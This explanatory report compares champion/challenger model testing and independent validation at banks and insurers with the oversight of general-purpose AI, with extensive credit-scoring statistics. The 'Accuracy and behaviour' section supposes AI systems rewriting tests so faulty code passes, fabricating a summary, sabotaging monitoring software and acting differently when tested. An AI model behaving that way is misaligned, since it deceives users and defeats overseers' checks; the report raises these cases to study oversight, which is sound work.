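# Champion and challenger models in finance as a template for overseeing AI

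## What are champion and challenger models, and why compare them with AI oversight?

Champion and challenger models are alternative ways of making the same decision, which a financial firm runs side by side to compare them. The champion is the model or decision rule now in use, and the challenger is the alternative being tested against it. Suppose a credit card lender receives 10,000 applications a month and scores them all with one model. It suspects that a second model is better, but wants to test it before using it for every application. The lender therefore has the second model decide 1,000 applications chosen at random, while the first decides the other 9,000. After a year or more, it compares the share of customers in each group who have fallen behind on their payments. Because the applications were assigned at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the models. This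 kind of test, in which the challenger decides a random share of real cases, is called a live split.

Lenders have split live cases between champion and challenger models since the 1980s. Banks and insurers also practise independent validation, in which people who neither built a model nor gain from its approval look for its faults. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have to find faults in systems they built and want to sell, and finance has decades of experience with that problem.

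### Models and model risk

A credit scorecard is a simple example of a model. It awards points for answers on an application form and for entries in a credit bureau's file, then ranks applicants by their total. Bank supervisors use the word more broadly. The 2017 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) defines a model as any quantitative method that applies theories and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The FDIC is one of three US agencies that supervise banks, and the other two had issued their version of the guidance in 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* of April 2026, which replaced this text, narrows the term to complex methods. It excludes simple arithmetic, and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

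The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told its examiners in its 1996 handbook *Credit Card Lending* that a scorecard does not by itself approve or reject anyone. Management chooses a cutoff score, and most banks have staff review applicants who score close to it. Lenders therefore often test a whole strategy. In *Adaptive Control*, FICO, a software company that sells systems for such tests, describes the champion as the business rules and analytic models that together make up the current best approach to a decision. A challenger may use the same scorecard as the champion and differ only in the cutoff. So a live split does not always compare models, and a better scorecard can lose to a worse one if its cutoff is badly placed.

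Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. A model can be wrong because of a mistake at any point from design to programming, or because it was given poor data. It can also become less accurate over time, even if nobody changes it. The OCC estimated in 1996 that a scorecard might stay predictive for five to seven years at a bank whose applicants did not change much, but that a bank whose applicants changed quickly might need a new one within two or three years.

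A sound model can still be misused. In a bulletin to bank chief executives, the OCC (1997) reported that its examiners had recently found some banks applying scoring models to products, groups of applicants or regions for which the models had not been developed, without checking that they worked there. Other banks made too many overrides, meaning decisions to accept or refuse an applicant against the score. Comparing two models is a weak defence against misuse. If a lender runs both in a region that neither was built for, one will still perform better than the other, but that is no evidence that the lender should use either.

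### Three things that "challenger" can mean

People who work with models use "challenger" to mean at least three things, and the evidence from a comparison depends on which one they mean.

The challenger in the opening example is a candidate to replace the champion. It makes real decisions about real customers, and the lender means to promote it if it wins. The OCC's 1996 handbook has a worked case. A bank raises credit limits by 20 percent a year on 85 percent of its eligible accounts. On three further groups of 5 percent each it tries something else: increases of 15 percent, increases of 25 percent, and no increase at all. If one of these serves the bank's objectives better, management may put it in the champion's place, and examiners should check that the bank tested it adequately first. (No scorecard differs between these groups. The contest is purely between rules.)

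A candidate has the great advantage of producing its own outcomes. But some customers get a worse decision than they would otherwise have had, and the bank bears the losses, so the groups are small. FICO's *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management* puts the challengers' usual share at under 10 percent of cases. Some challengers in a live split are there to gather data rather than to win. In *In a changing market, use decision strategies to learn*, Andrew Jennings, then FICO's chief research officer, advised lenders to design some challengers for "controlled variation", which would supply data that strategies close to current practice would not. Such a challenger still acts on real customers, so it has the same drawbacks as a candidate.

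A silent parallel model carries none of them. In this setup, called a shadow run, the model receives the same cases as the champion, and the firm records its outputs but never acts on them. A shadow run can cover every case instead of a tenth, and it shows exactly where the two models disagree, but it often can't show which one was right. For example, if the champion rejects an applicant whom the silent model would have approved, the lender makes no loan, so there is no repayment record to check the decision against.

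The difficulty doesn't arise when the bank will see the outcome whichever model it follows, as with a forecast of losses on loans it has already made. The FDIC describes a test of this kind called "parallel outcomes analysis". After adjusting a model, a bank checks the forecasts of both the original and the adjusted version against what later happened. If the adjusted version does no better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the original.

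The third kind of challenger is a benchmark that validators build or obtain only to check the champion, never to make decisions. Some benchmarks could not replace the champion. For example, the FDIC notes that a bank can compare its everyday model for pricing securities and derivatives with one that is more accurate but takes too long to run daily. For credit cards, the OCC mentioned in the 2021 edition of its handbook that a bank could compare its custom score with a generic one bought from outside, provided that it used a sample on which neither model had been developed.

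A benchmark is only another estimate. When it disagrees with the champion, validators have a reason to investigate, but they can't yet conclude that the champion is wrong, because the gap may come from different data or methods. It is easier to read too much into agreement. The FDIC cautioned banks against taking too much comfort from a close match. Two models that share data or assumptions can be wrong about the same cases, which statisticians call correlated errors.

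The same software can take all of these roles in turn. A lender might run a new model silently for some months, then give it a tenth of applications, and validators might keep the replaced champion as a benchmark. But the distinction between the roles matters a good deal when the system under test could do damage. Unlike a shadow run or a benchmark, a live split gives real work and real users to an AI system that may be prone to sabotage. The candidate, which gives the best evidence in consumer credit, may therefore be the least suitable challenger for AI.

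### From card portfolios to bank supervision

Strategy testing in consumer credit goes back to the mid-1980s, when FICO, then called Fair Isaac, launched TRIAD. The system automates decisions about existing customers, such as credit limits and the re-issue of cards. FICO called the testing method adaptive control. FICO's *How to Get Started with Adaptive Control* explains that "champion/challenger" became the common label because most transactions get the approach the lender expects to be best, and a few, chosen at random, get an alternative.

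The method spread widely. According to CU Times' *Navy Federal Depends on TRIAD to Help Automate Human Decisions* (2007), a Fair Isaac director said TRIAD had about 300 users, covering some 65 percent of the world's credit card accounts. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, and some of those accounts may never have been in a test, but it suggests that tools for strategy testing were common by then. Regulators had noticed the method by 1996, when the OCC's handbook included a glossary entry for champion/challenger strategies and mentioned their use in authorising purchases, collecting debts and setting limits. The FDIC's *Glossary* of 2007 has a similar entry, for approaches that test alternatives against an existing strategy.

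Challengers began as a way to earn more, not to catch bad models. In the OCC's worked example, the objectives were to get customers to use more of their credit, to keep them, and to have them carry larger balances. The main precaution was keeping the test groups small.

The search for faults developed separately in bank supervision. The OCC's 1997 bulletin on scoring models was an early step. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued general guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7 and OCC 2011-12 (hereafter the 2011 guidance). On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with the 2026 guidance, which the Federal Reserve announced in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's parallel bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the 1997 bulletin.

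Both the old and the new guidance call for "effective challenge", which is easily confused with having a challenger model. Effective challenge means criticism by objective experts who have the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed. A bank can easily have a challenger model without effective challenge if the same team builds both the champion and the challenger, chooses the measure of success and picks the winner, because nobody independent has examined either model.

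### Accuracy and behaviour

General-purpose AI means a model that can do many tasks it was not specifically built for. The familiar example is the large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text and can draft a contract, write software or, with access to a computer, carry out a long piece of work by itself. Misbehaviour is anything such a system does that its developer or user did not want. Here are three invented examples. A programmer asks an AI system to repair a faulty program, and the system rewrites the tests so that the faulty program passes. A manager asks for a summary of a report, and the system, unable to open the file, makes up a summary and presents it as genuine. An engineer asks a system to improve the software that monitors other AI systems, and the system deliberately leaves a gap in that software.

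Finance is a good place to look for help with overseeing AI. AI developers regularly replace one model with the next, so they have a champion and a candidate even if they don't use those terms. Financial models are also no longer just simple scorecards. The OCC noted in 2021 that some banks were using neural networks for credit scoring, and that the opacity of these models was a problem for risk management. The Federal Reserve now acknowledges that when a model's theory is hard to examine, comparing the model with others may be the more practical check. Overseers of AI would like a check of this kind, because it doesn't require a full understanding of how the model works inside.

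The trouble is that the method measures how well a model predicts an event the bank has defined in advance. A credit score, for instance, might predict whether a customer will fall 90 days behind on payments. Many scoring models look 24 to 36 months ahead. After that, the payment record supplies the ground truth, a known outcome against which the bank can mark both champion and challenger. The wait is long and the record is imperfect, but there is little dispute about what counts as a right answer.

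If the same procedure were applied to the AI system that rewrote the tests, comparing its outputs with recorded outcomes would count the job as a success, because the recorded outcome is that every test passed. A challenger that honestly reported that it could not repair the program would look like the worse model, so the procedure would promote the system that misbehaved.

A system that cheats fails its design objective, so by definition it is a wrong model, which is an ordinary form of model risk. That classification does not help the tester much, because the usual checks for a wrong model look for a gap between output and outcome, and here the system has closed the gap by tampering with the measure. Cheating does not count as misuse either, since the programmer's request was reasonable. Testing is also harder than it is for a scorecard, which gives the same applicant the same points whether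 a validator or a loan officer runs it. A general-purpose model may be able to detect that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and act differently when it is not being tested.

Finance, then, mostly tests whether a number is accurate. Overseers of general-purpose AI must test both accuracy and how a system behaves while producing its answer, even when the answer looks fine. A second model can help with the second task only if it can reveal behavior that the recorded result doesn't show.

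## How does a lender run a challenger against the model in use?

A lender normally tests a challenger in stages, first on past applications and then in a shadow run. It gives the challenger a share of real decisions only if the earlier results look good. This live split gives the best evidence, but it can take years and lose money, so the earlier stages are useful mainly for ruling out challengers that aren't worth testing live.

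The lender should decide what counts as winning before the test starts. FICO calls this perhaps the most problematic step in setting up a test, because managers may disagree about whether they want profit or loyal customers, and over what period. *Champion/Challenger collections strategy testing* (2009), from the credit bureau Experian, recommends a test plan with a sample size, success criteria and a timetable.

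The choice of measure can decide the winner. Prado, de Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *JUBILEE*, simulated debt collection on a million loans at a time and compared four collection policies. Sending a collector to the debtor's home ranked last by balance recovered minus the discount first offered, but first by cash collected. A lender that picks its measure after seeing the results can often find one that favors the policy it prefers.

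### Replay and shadow run

In a replay, the lender runs the challenger over old applications and compares its ratings with what happened to the loans. The applications should come from a later period than the data used to build the challenger, or the test will mostly measure how well the model fits data it has already seen. *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) compares the 20 percent of car loans that a new model rated riskiest with the 20 percent that a bank's own model rated riskiest. Each group held 85,967 loans, of which 5,157 went bad in the new model's group and 4,748 in the bank's. The challenger therefore caught 409 more bad loans for the same number flagged. Lenders call this a swap-set analysis because it focuses on the loans that move into or out of the flagged group when one model replaces another.

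A replay is quick because the outcomes are already on file. GDS Link's *How Champion Challenger Testing Prevents Portfolio Spikes* advertises software that reruns a year of applications through a proposed strategy. But only loans that the lender made have outcomes. The car-loan comparison shows that the challenger would have flagged more of the bad loans on the books, but it can't show how applicants the bank turned away would have repaid. A replay may also overstate the challenger's advantage if the champion has already rejected the applicants it rated worst, because the champion's scores will then be less able to distinguish among those who remain.

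Old records also mislead when staff acted on information that was never recorded. In one version of Prado and colleagues' simulation, debtors who were harder to collect from got more intensive contact, for reasons the records did not show. Home visits therefore went disproportionately to difficult cases and looked less effective than they were. Methods that estimated the value of a visit policy from these records put it about a fifth too low. Several of them gave almost the same wrong estimate because they reduce to nearly the same formula. When the researchers removed the hidden influence on who got a visit, most of the methods showed no detectable error. A real lender cannot remove that influence from its old records, and may not know it is there.

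In a shadow run, the challenger scores today's applications instead of old ones. This is the challenger's first test on the live data feed, so it can expose faults such as a field that was complete in the development data but arrives empty in production. The run also shows how many of today's applicants the challenger would approve.

Once the loans have had time to go bad, the lender can count how many defaulted among those that the champion approved but the challenger would have refused. Applicants whom the champion refused have no repayment record, so a shadow run can show that a challenger would have avoided bad loans, but not that it would have approved good loans that the champion turned down.

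### How many loans a live split needs

A live split fills that gap by using the challenger to make real lending decisions. FICO advises lenders to run the champion in every arm of the test first. Any difference between the arms must then come from chance or a fault in the system, and the lender can find the fault before a challenger changes any customer's decision. The challenger should replace the champion in one of the arms only after this check.

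The champion and challenger should approve the same share of applicants, so lenders compare their default rates at a fixed approval rate. Otherwise a challenger can show a lower default rate just by being stricter. In *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026), a single modelling approach produced a default rate of 2.81 percent when it approved 95 percent of applicants, 2.25 percent at 90 percent approval and 1.60 percent at 80 percent. Stricter approval cut the default rate by more than two-fifths without any improvement in the model.

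Suppose that 4.0 percent of the champion's approved loans default within a year, and the lender hopes that the challenger will bring this down to 3.5 percent. The lender wants no more than a 5 percent chance of announcing a difference if there is none (the significance level). It also wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the half-point improvement if it is real (the power). With an equal split, the number of loans needed in each arm is approximately

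n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the champion's default rate and p₂ the challenger's. The 1.96 corresponds to 5 percent significance, counting differences in either direction, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power. The first factor is 7.84, the square bracket is 0.0384 + 0.0338 = 0.0722, and the squared difference is 0.000025, which gives about 22,600 loans per arm.

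Most lenders would not send half their applicants to an unproven model. If the champion keeps 90 percent of applicants, the lender makes nine loans with it for each loan made with the challenger. The champion's term in the square bracket is then divided by nine, so the bracket becomes 0.0338 + 0.0384/9 = 0.0381. The test needs about 11,900 loans made with the challenger, during which the lender makes about 107,000 with the champion.

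To convert these numbers into time, we can use the lender from the start of the report, which receives 10,000 applications a month, and assume it approves 60 percent of them.

| | Equal split | 90/10 split |
|---|---|---|
| Loans by the challenger | 22,600 | 11,900 |
| Loans by the champion | 22,600 | 107,000 |
| Months needed to make the loans | 7.5 | 20 |
| Months until the last one-year outcome | 19.5 | 32 |

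The 90/10 split roughly halves the number of loans that depend on the challenger, but the test takes a year longer. With a single month's intake, 600 loans in the challenger's arm and 5,400 in the champion's, the lender could reliably detect an improvement only if defaults fell from 4.0 percent to about 2.2 percent. Halving the improvement that the lender wants to detect roughly quadruples the required sample, and detecting changes in events much rarer than default requires far larger samples.

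The lender can cut these numbers by running both models on every application, whichever one decides it. The two will usually agree, and those cases add noise without helping to tell the models apart. Suppose the models approve equally many applicants but differ on one loan in ten. The whole half-point gap must then come from that tenth, so the default rates there must differ by five points, for example 9 percent against 4 percent. By the same formula, the lender needs about 380 disputed loans from each arm, which means about 3,800 loans per arm in total instead of 22,600. The saving is smaller when the models disagree more often, but a lender that keeps shadow scores during a live split gets it with little extra work.

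No test design removes the wait for outcomes. A common target in credit modelling is whether a borrower falls 90 days behind within 12 months of getting the loan, according to *PDx* (Amed, Chan and Banerjee, 2025). The newest loans used to build a challenger for that target are already a year old on its first day. After a 32-month test, those loans would be more than three and a half years old. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* simulates a deployment in which the relevant outcomes were still two years away when the model went into use.

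### What to measure besides the default rate

The default rate at a given approval rate measures a model's performance at only one cutoff. Lenders may move the cutoff later, so they also want to know how well the model ranks applicants across the whole range. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every defaulter as riskier than every borrower who repaid has an AUC of 1. Many lenders instead quote the Gini coefficient, which equals 2 × AUC − 1, so an AUC of 0.80 is a Gini of 0.60.

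Neither number measures how accurate the predicted probabilities are. If a lender doubled every probability a model produced, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but the forecast of losses would double. Calibration is the match between predicted and actual rates. In the worked example, if the challenger is well calibrated and predicts an average default rate of 3.5 percent, about 417 of its 11,900 loans should default, give or take about 40. If 480 borrowers defaulted, the lender should doubt the probabilities, even if the ranking was good.

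A model that ranks borrowers well can be useful even if it is not calibrated. The car-loan challenger's builders gave extra weight to bad loans during training, so its outputs were not default probabilities, and they warned that it could be used only for ranking. A bank could use such a model to decide whom to refuse, but would need to adjust its outputs before using them to set interest rates or estimate losses. The FDIC's 2017 guidance also separates tests of rank-ordering from tests of absolute accuracy, and recommends using a range of tests because each has weaknesses.

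Lenders also track population drift, meaning change in the mix of people who apply. A common measure is the population stability index. The lender sorts applicants into score bands and compares each band's share of applicants now with its share when the model was built:

PSI = sum over bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose five bands each hold 20 percent of applicants at first. If the riskiest band grows to 30 percent and the others shrink to 17.5 percent each, the index rises from 0 to about 0.054. The lender can calculate the index every month because it needs no repayment data, but it only measures a change in who is applying. The model might still rank the new applicants well, or it might fail on a population whose scores look unchanged.

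In a live split, both models run over the same months and in the same economy, so neither gains an advantage from when the test ran. Drift can still make the result out of date by the time it arrives. Amed and colleagues propose a faster approach, in which the lender retrains its challengers regularly and picks the best performer on data from a later period than the training data. In their tests, models built from many decision trees classified defaulters best but needed frequent updates, while logistic regression and neural networks deteriorated more. Even if the lender compares models every month, it has to wait for outcomes, so with a 12-month target it picks the model that was best for last year's borrowers.

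### The applicants nobody lent to

Even a live split doesn't show whether an applicant whom both models rejected would have repaid. *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023) describes this as the "bank loan problem". The lender scores +1 if it accepts an applicant who repays, −1 if it accepts one who doesn't, and 0 if it rejects the applicant, so it can't tell a mistaken rejection from a correct one. The next model's training data will have the same gap, because the lender will train it on the people that earlier models approved.

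Lenders use reject inference to estimate the missing outcomes. The simplest version treats every rejected applicant as a defaulter. A second approach trains a model on approved loans, uses it to predict the outcomes of the rejects, and adds the predictions to the training data. A variant called "parceling" sorts rejects into score bands and assumes a default rate for each, usually higher than that of approved borrowers with similar scores. Reweighting leaves the rejects out but gives more weight to approved borrowers who resemble them.

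All of these methods need an assumption about people whose repayment the lender has never seen. A model trained on approved applicants may make confident but wrong predictions about rejects, and a new model trained on those predictions will learn the same errors. Reweighting fails when no approved borrower resembles a certain kind of reject. Overrides add to the problem because, if loan officers turned people down over a court judgment that isn't in the data, a reject and an approved borrower may have identical data but very different risks.

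Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could check such methods against real outcomes in *Fighting Sampling Bias*. They had data from Monedo, an online lender, on 39,579 accepted and 18,047 rejected applications for small loans in Spain. Monedo had also approved 1,967 other applications at random, including some from people it would normally have refused. Borrowers fell behind for at least three months in a row on 39 percent of the ordinary accepted loans and 66 percent of the randomly approved ones.

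The researchers trained scoring models in ten ways and tested each on the random sample. Ignoring the rejects gave an AUC of 0.798. Treating all rejects as bad lowered it to 0.668, while parceling and reweighting both raised it to about 0.804. Their own method did best, at 0.817. It infers outcomes only for rejects that are neither too similar to the accepted applicants nor too different from them. At approval rates between 20 and 40 percent, it cut the share of approved loans that were bad from 23.9 to 22.1 percent.

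Those gains are useful, but the measurement errors were much larger. When the researchers estimated a model's AUC from accepted loans alone, they typically missed its true value on the random sample by 0.123, nearly seven times the improvement from the best training method. Some of that error might cancel out when a lender compares two models on the same loans, but this isn't guaranteed. Kozodoi and colleagues cut the typical error to 0.011 by including rejected applicants in the test. They assigned each one a random outcome, with a probability based on past scores, calculated the AUC, and averaged it over many repetitions. They conclude that reject inference has modest potential and that lenders have more to gain from better evaluation.

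The random sample made all this checkable, and a lender can create one by randomly approving a small share of the people it would otherwise reject. The lender in the worked example rejects 4,000 applicants a month. If it approved 2 percent of them at random, it would make 960 such loans a year, each representing 50 rejected applicants. If 15 percent of these borrowers defaulted, the lender would have about 144 defaults, roughly 105 more than on the same number of ordinary loans, and could estimate the default rate among its rejected applicants to within about 2.3 percentage points.

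Some of that cost falls on borrowers who take on debts they can't repay. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes a floor on how far below the cutoff the lender will go and a cap on how often it lends there. The floor saves money, but the lender doesn't learn whether applicants below it would have repaid. Few researchers have had access to data from loans made below the cutoff. Kozodoi and colleagues name only a series of papers by Banasik and Crook, the first from 2003, as having used a similar sample.

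### Scoring the old and new versions on the same outcomes

Parallel outcomes analysis, which the 2011 guidance recommended for adjusted models, avoids the missing-outcome problem when the event being forecast will happen whichever model the bank follows. Suppose a bank adjusts its model for losses on existing loans. For the next year, the original model forecasts losses of $50 million and the adjusted one forecasts $56 million. Actual losses are $60 million, so the original missed by $10 million and the adjusted model by $4 million. Both were tested in the same economy, so an unexpected recession can't explain the difference.

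One year is weak evidence, because an adjustment that simply raised every forecast would improve accuracy in any bad year and reduce it in a good one. The bank should repeat the comparison over several periods or many groups of loans. It also has to use outcomes from after the adjustment, because banks often adjust a model that has just failed, and a version fitted to that failure will naturally do better on it. Validators also keep the test period separate when they back-test a model. In its 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve keeps outcomes analysis as part of validation but doesn't mention the parallel form when describing it.

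For loan approvals, parallel scoring works only on the loans that were made, so it has the same blind spot as a replay.

### Looking early and testing many challengers

Managers running a 32-month test are tempted to check the results every month and stop when the challenger is ahead. But the 5 percent significance level is valid only if they check once, at a sample size chosen in advance. If they check five times at even intervals, each time at the 5 percent level, the chance of declaring a difference between two identical models rises to about 14 percent. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) notes that this chance approaches 100 percent if they keep checking forever.

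A lender can soundly check results before the comparison ends if it uses a test designed for early looks. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) offers a replacement for the ordinary significance test that stays reliable whenever the user decides to stop. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) tried a test of this kind on simulated surveys with no real effect, checking after every 10 respondents from 100 up to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while the anytime-valid tests kept the false positive rate below 5 percent. The drawback is that an anytime-valid test needs stronger evidence at each look, because it must allow for looks that may never happen.

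A lender with a fixed deadline can instead plan a limited number of looks at the results, with boundaries for stopping at each. Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Peek*, applied such a design to about 2,000 online experiments at Meta. It shortened the average test from 14 days to about 8 and kept error rates in line with their targets. They also warn that staff can undo the design by ignoring it. If a test crosses the boundary for failure and its owner continues it, the new version gets extra chances to win by luck.

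Meta's experiments last days, while loans take months to mature, so a lender shouldn't expect the same saving. Early in a credit test, the only results are from borrowers who stopped paying almost at once, and they may differ from those who default in month ten. The best reason to check results early is to prevent harm. The lender can set a boundary in advance for dropping a challenger whose early defaults are clearly too high, and wait until the loans have matured before deciding whether to promote a challenger.

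*Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) points out that testing many challengers, like looking at the results repeatedly, raises the chance of a false positive. If a lender tests ten challengers that are no different from the champion, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one appears different at the 5 percent significance level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Comparing every challenger with the same champion arm makes the tests dependent, which lowers the figure somewhat. The simplest correction is to divide the significance threshold by ten, to 0.5 percent for each challenger. In the worked example, that would raise the number of loans needed per arm by about 70 percent.

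Both habits also lead lenders to expect too much. The challenger that looks best out of ten, or that happened to be ahead when the test stopped, probably owes some of its lead to luck, so its results will usually be less impressive after promotion. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and Perini and colleagues recommend correcting the estimated gain for it. A lender can also run a small final test on the winner alone.

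Running fewer, better-chosen challengers also helps. FICO suggests spreading them around the champion so that the lender can infer how untested strategies in between would perform. It recommends this because, when each round takes a year, a badly chosen set of challengers can waste several years.

### Letting early results change the split

A fixed split keeps sending applicants to the worse model until the test ends. Bandit methods change each model's share as results come in. The name comes from a gambler choosing between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. The gambler wants to play the best machine, but has to play the others to find out which it is. *Profitable Bandits* (2018) describes a lender's similar choice between using a client to improve its risk estimates and treating that client according to the estimates it already has. In *Reinforcement Learning in Credit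 Scoring and Underwriting* (2022), the payout is the interest earned if the borrower repays, or the capital lost if not.

Bandit methods lose much of their advantage with loans because outcomes arrive late. In the equal split above, the lender makes all 45,200 loans within eight months, before it has any one-year outcomes, so a bandit method would have nothing to respond to. It could use early missed payments instead, but then it would favour whichever model looks good in the first few months.

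A changing split also makes the final comparison harder. If the challenger gets 10 percent of applicants in spring and 60 percent in autumn, its loans come mostly from autumn, and a simple comparison of default rates can't separate the effect of the model from that of the season. The lender can correct for this if it records each applicant's probability of being assigned to each model. It will still have few loans from the model that fell behind, so it will have only a rough estimate of how badly that model performed.

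Spreading random choices over many alternatives also provides little evidence about each one. Prado and colleagues randomised 8 percent of eligible collection decisions, about 59,000 per run, but fewer than 1,500 of these matched any one policy they wanted to evaluate. Estimates from the randomised decisions avoided the large error in the ordinary records, but for the home-visit policy their margins of uncertainty were about three times as wide. A lender that wants a clear verdict on one challenger is usually better off with a fixed split. Bandit methods suit decisions with quick results, such as which payment reminder to send.

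### Promote, drop or keep testing

Experian gives the simplest promotion rule, which is that the challenger becomes the champion if it meets or exceeds the expectations in the test plan. Experian adds that the lender should first check for practical limits on using the challenger for all accounts. For example, a collections strategy that needs many phone calls might work on a tenth of accounts but overwhelm the call centre when used on all of them.

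A lender may also decide to wait, particularly when the challenger is still improving. *The Challenger* (Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues, 2025) studies a lender that gains access to new data about applicants. The champion was trained on years of loans without those data, while the challenger can be trained only on the few loans made since they became available. The challenger may start out worse than the champion and later overtake it, but each month of waiting adds data and retraining costs and delays any benefit.

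A lender can use one of several rules to decide whether to switch to the challenger. Under a "greedy" rule, the lender calculates a range for the value of switching at each review. If the whole range is above zero, the lender switches. If the whole range is below zero, the lender stops testing and normally drops the challenger. Otherwise, the test continues. The width of the range is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test loans, so four times as many loans halve it. Under a "one-shot" rule, the lender makes a single decision on a date fixed in advance. Under a "look-ahead" rule, the lender estimates how fast the challenger is improving, projects that trend, and stops testing only when waiting no longer looks worthwhile.

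Digalakis and colleagues tested the rules on 705,302 loans from LendingClub, an online lending platform. About 21 percent of the loans had defaulted. The champion used seven facts about each loan and borrower, and the challenger used 29. The greedy rule sometimes dropped promising challengers because early results were noisy. The one-shot rule did well only when its date happened to be right. The look-ahead rule was the most stable and came close to the best decision possible with hindsight. Dropping a challenger that would eventually have won can still be right if it is improving too slowly for the gain to cover the cost of waiting. The basic analysis assumes that each new loan's outcome is known by the next review. A real lender would have to account for waiting a year or more for that outcome, which raises the cost of giving a challenger time to improve.

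The rule need not trigger promotion automatically. In the small-business lending system described in *AI-BAAM* (2025), the software periodically retrains challengers and evaluates them alongside the champion. When a challenger consistently does better, the software alerts bank officers, who review the results and promote the new model. The system also rates each business with two models, an older scorecard based on credit bureau data and a newer model based on cash flow, and adopts whichever rating shows the higher risk. This protects the bank when one model misses a danger that the other detects, but a false alarm from either can lead the bank to deny a sound business a loan.

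## What do independent validators check at banks and insurers?

Banks and insurers have independent validators examine a model, normally before its first use and again at intervals afterwards. A live split isn't enough because it compares two models only on the cases and months it covers. It can't show whether the winner rests on sensible assumptions, whether staff will use it for its intended purpose, or how it would perform in a recession. Often, the people running the test also built one of the models.

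### Incentives, competence and influence

In its 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve said effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A review can fail if any one of them is missing. A validator whose bonus rises when the bank launches a model has a reason not to look hard for faults. A validator who can't follow the mathematics will miss errors, however independent they are. And a capable, disinterested validator achieves nothing if the business can ignore the report.

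US supervisors suggested that banks could base validators' pay on the quality of their reviews, and give them explicit authority to challenge developers and take unresolved problems to senior managers. The best evidence that validators have influence is a record of models that the bank changed or restricted because of their findings. If a validation team's work has never led to a change, the bank's models may be excellent, but a supervisor should first suspect that the bank ignores the team.

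A model's users often notice faults early, but banks can't leave validation to them. According to the 2011 guidance, users are less likely to question an error in their favour. A trader will complain if a pricing model undervalues their positions, but may not report an overvaluation that makes their results look better. Users may also assume that a model is safe because the business is making money with it.

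Independent validators usually know a model less well than its developers do, so supervisors allowed developers to run some of the validation tests, provided that an independent person reviewed the work and did further testing. Supervisors also wanted documentation that would let someone new to the model understand how it works and where it fails. Internal auditors then check the validators' work, and auditors who have validated models themselves should not assess the whole system.

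### Conceptual soundness

Validators first examine the reasoning behind a model, which supervisors call its conceptual soundness. They read the developers' documentation and ask why the developers chose its method and data, and how the alternatives performed.

Suppose a bank has a new model to forecast mortgage losses in a recession. The developers fitted it to US loans made between 2012 and 2019, when house prices were generally rising. The model may predict losses in those years very well but have learned almost nothing about falling prices. Testing it on other loans from the same years won't reveal this, but a validator can find the weakness by reading the description of the data. Validators may also rebuild the developers' dataset and discover, for example, that two files show different numbers of defaulting borrowers.

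Validators use sensitivity analysis, which means changing a model's inputs and watching how its outputs change. Suppose the model forecasts losses of $50 million at an unemployment rate of 6.0 percent, $51 million at 6.1 percent and $60 million at 6.2 percent. There is no obvious economic reason for losses to jump at that point, so the model may be unstable. Validators also change several inputs together, because the combination can have an effect that no single change reveals. They try extreme values to find where the model stops giving sensible answers.

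*Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), defines a model's "operating boundaries" as the range of data that developers used to estimate it. Banks should record these boundaries and assume that the model is riskier outside them. The mortgage model would be outside its boundaries in the recession the bank wants it to forecast.

A bank that buys a model may not see its code or training data. In that case, the 2011 guidance advised banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, and to check the model's forecasts against their own results. Validators can learn a lot about a closed model this way, but they may miss a weakness that appears only for inputs they didn't test.

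### Monitoring, overrides and benchmarks

A model with a sound design can still go wrong in operation, so validators check that the data feed is complete, that the code does what the documentation describes, and that reports show the outputs correctly. The bank should let only approved people change the code and log every change. Spreadsheets that staff build for themselves are especially prone to error.

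Monitoring also covers overrides. A high override rate suggests that the model has a fault or that staff don't trust it. The 2011 guidance told banks to track both the number of overrides and their results, because overrides that consistently outperform the model are a sign that it needs revising. For loans, a bank can track results only when staff approve an applicant the model would have refused, since refused applicants have no repayment record.

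The PRA expects an independent review of each adjustment that managers make to a model's output, such as adding 10 percent to every loss forecast. It also wants managers to see the results with and without the adjustment. A bank that makes the same adjustment year after year should consider whether the model's design is at fault.

When validators compare a model with a benchmark, they should decide how large a gap to expect, given how the two differ, and investigate any larger gap. A close match can still give a bank what the 2011 guidance called "a false degree of comfort".

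Some simple arithmetic shows how much the comfort depends on the benchmark. Suppose validators think there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a serious fault. If the model is sound, the benchmark will match it 90 percent of the time. If the model is faulty, a benchmark built from different data and methods will match it only 10 percent of the time. After a match, the chance of a fault falls to

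(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 2.7 percent

Now suppose the benchmark uses the same data as the model, so it matches a faulty model 80 percent of the time. The same calculation then gives an 18 percent chance that the model is faulty, hardly lower than before the test. Both benchmarks produce the same reassuring chart, so validators have to know how a benchmark was built to judge how strongly its agreement supports the model.

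### Outcomes analysis and the Basel back-test

Outcomes analysis compares a model's forecasts with what later happened. Validators set an acceptable range around the forecast in advance. If the outcome falls outside that range, they try to find out whether the model left out something important, whether it handled the right factors incorrectly, or whether the miss was due to chance.

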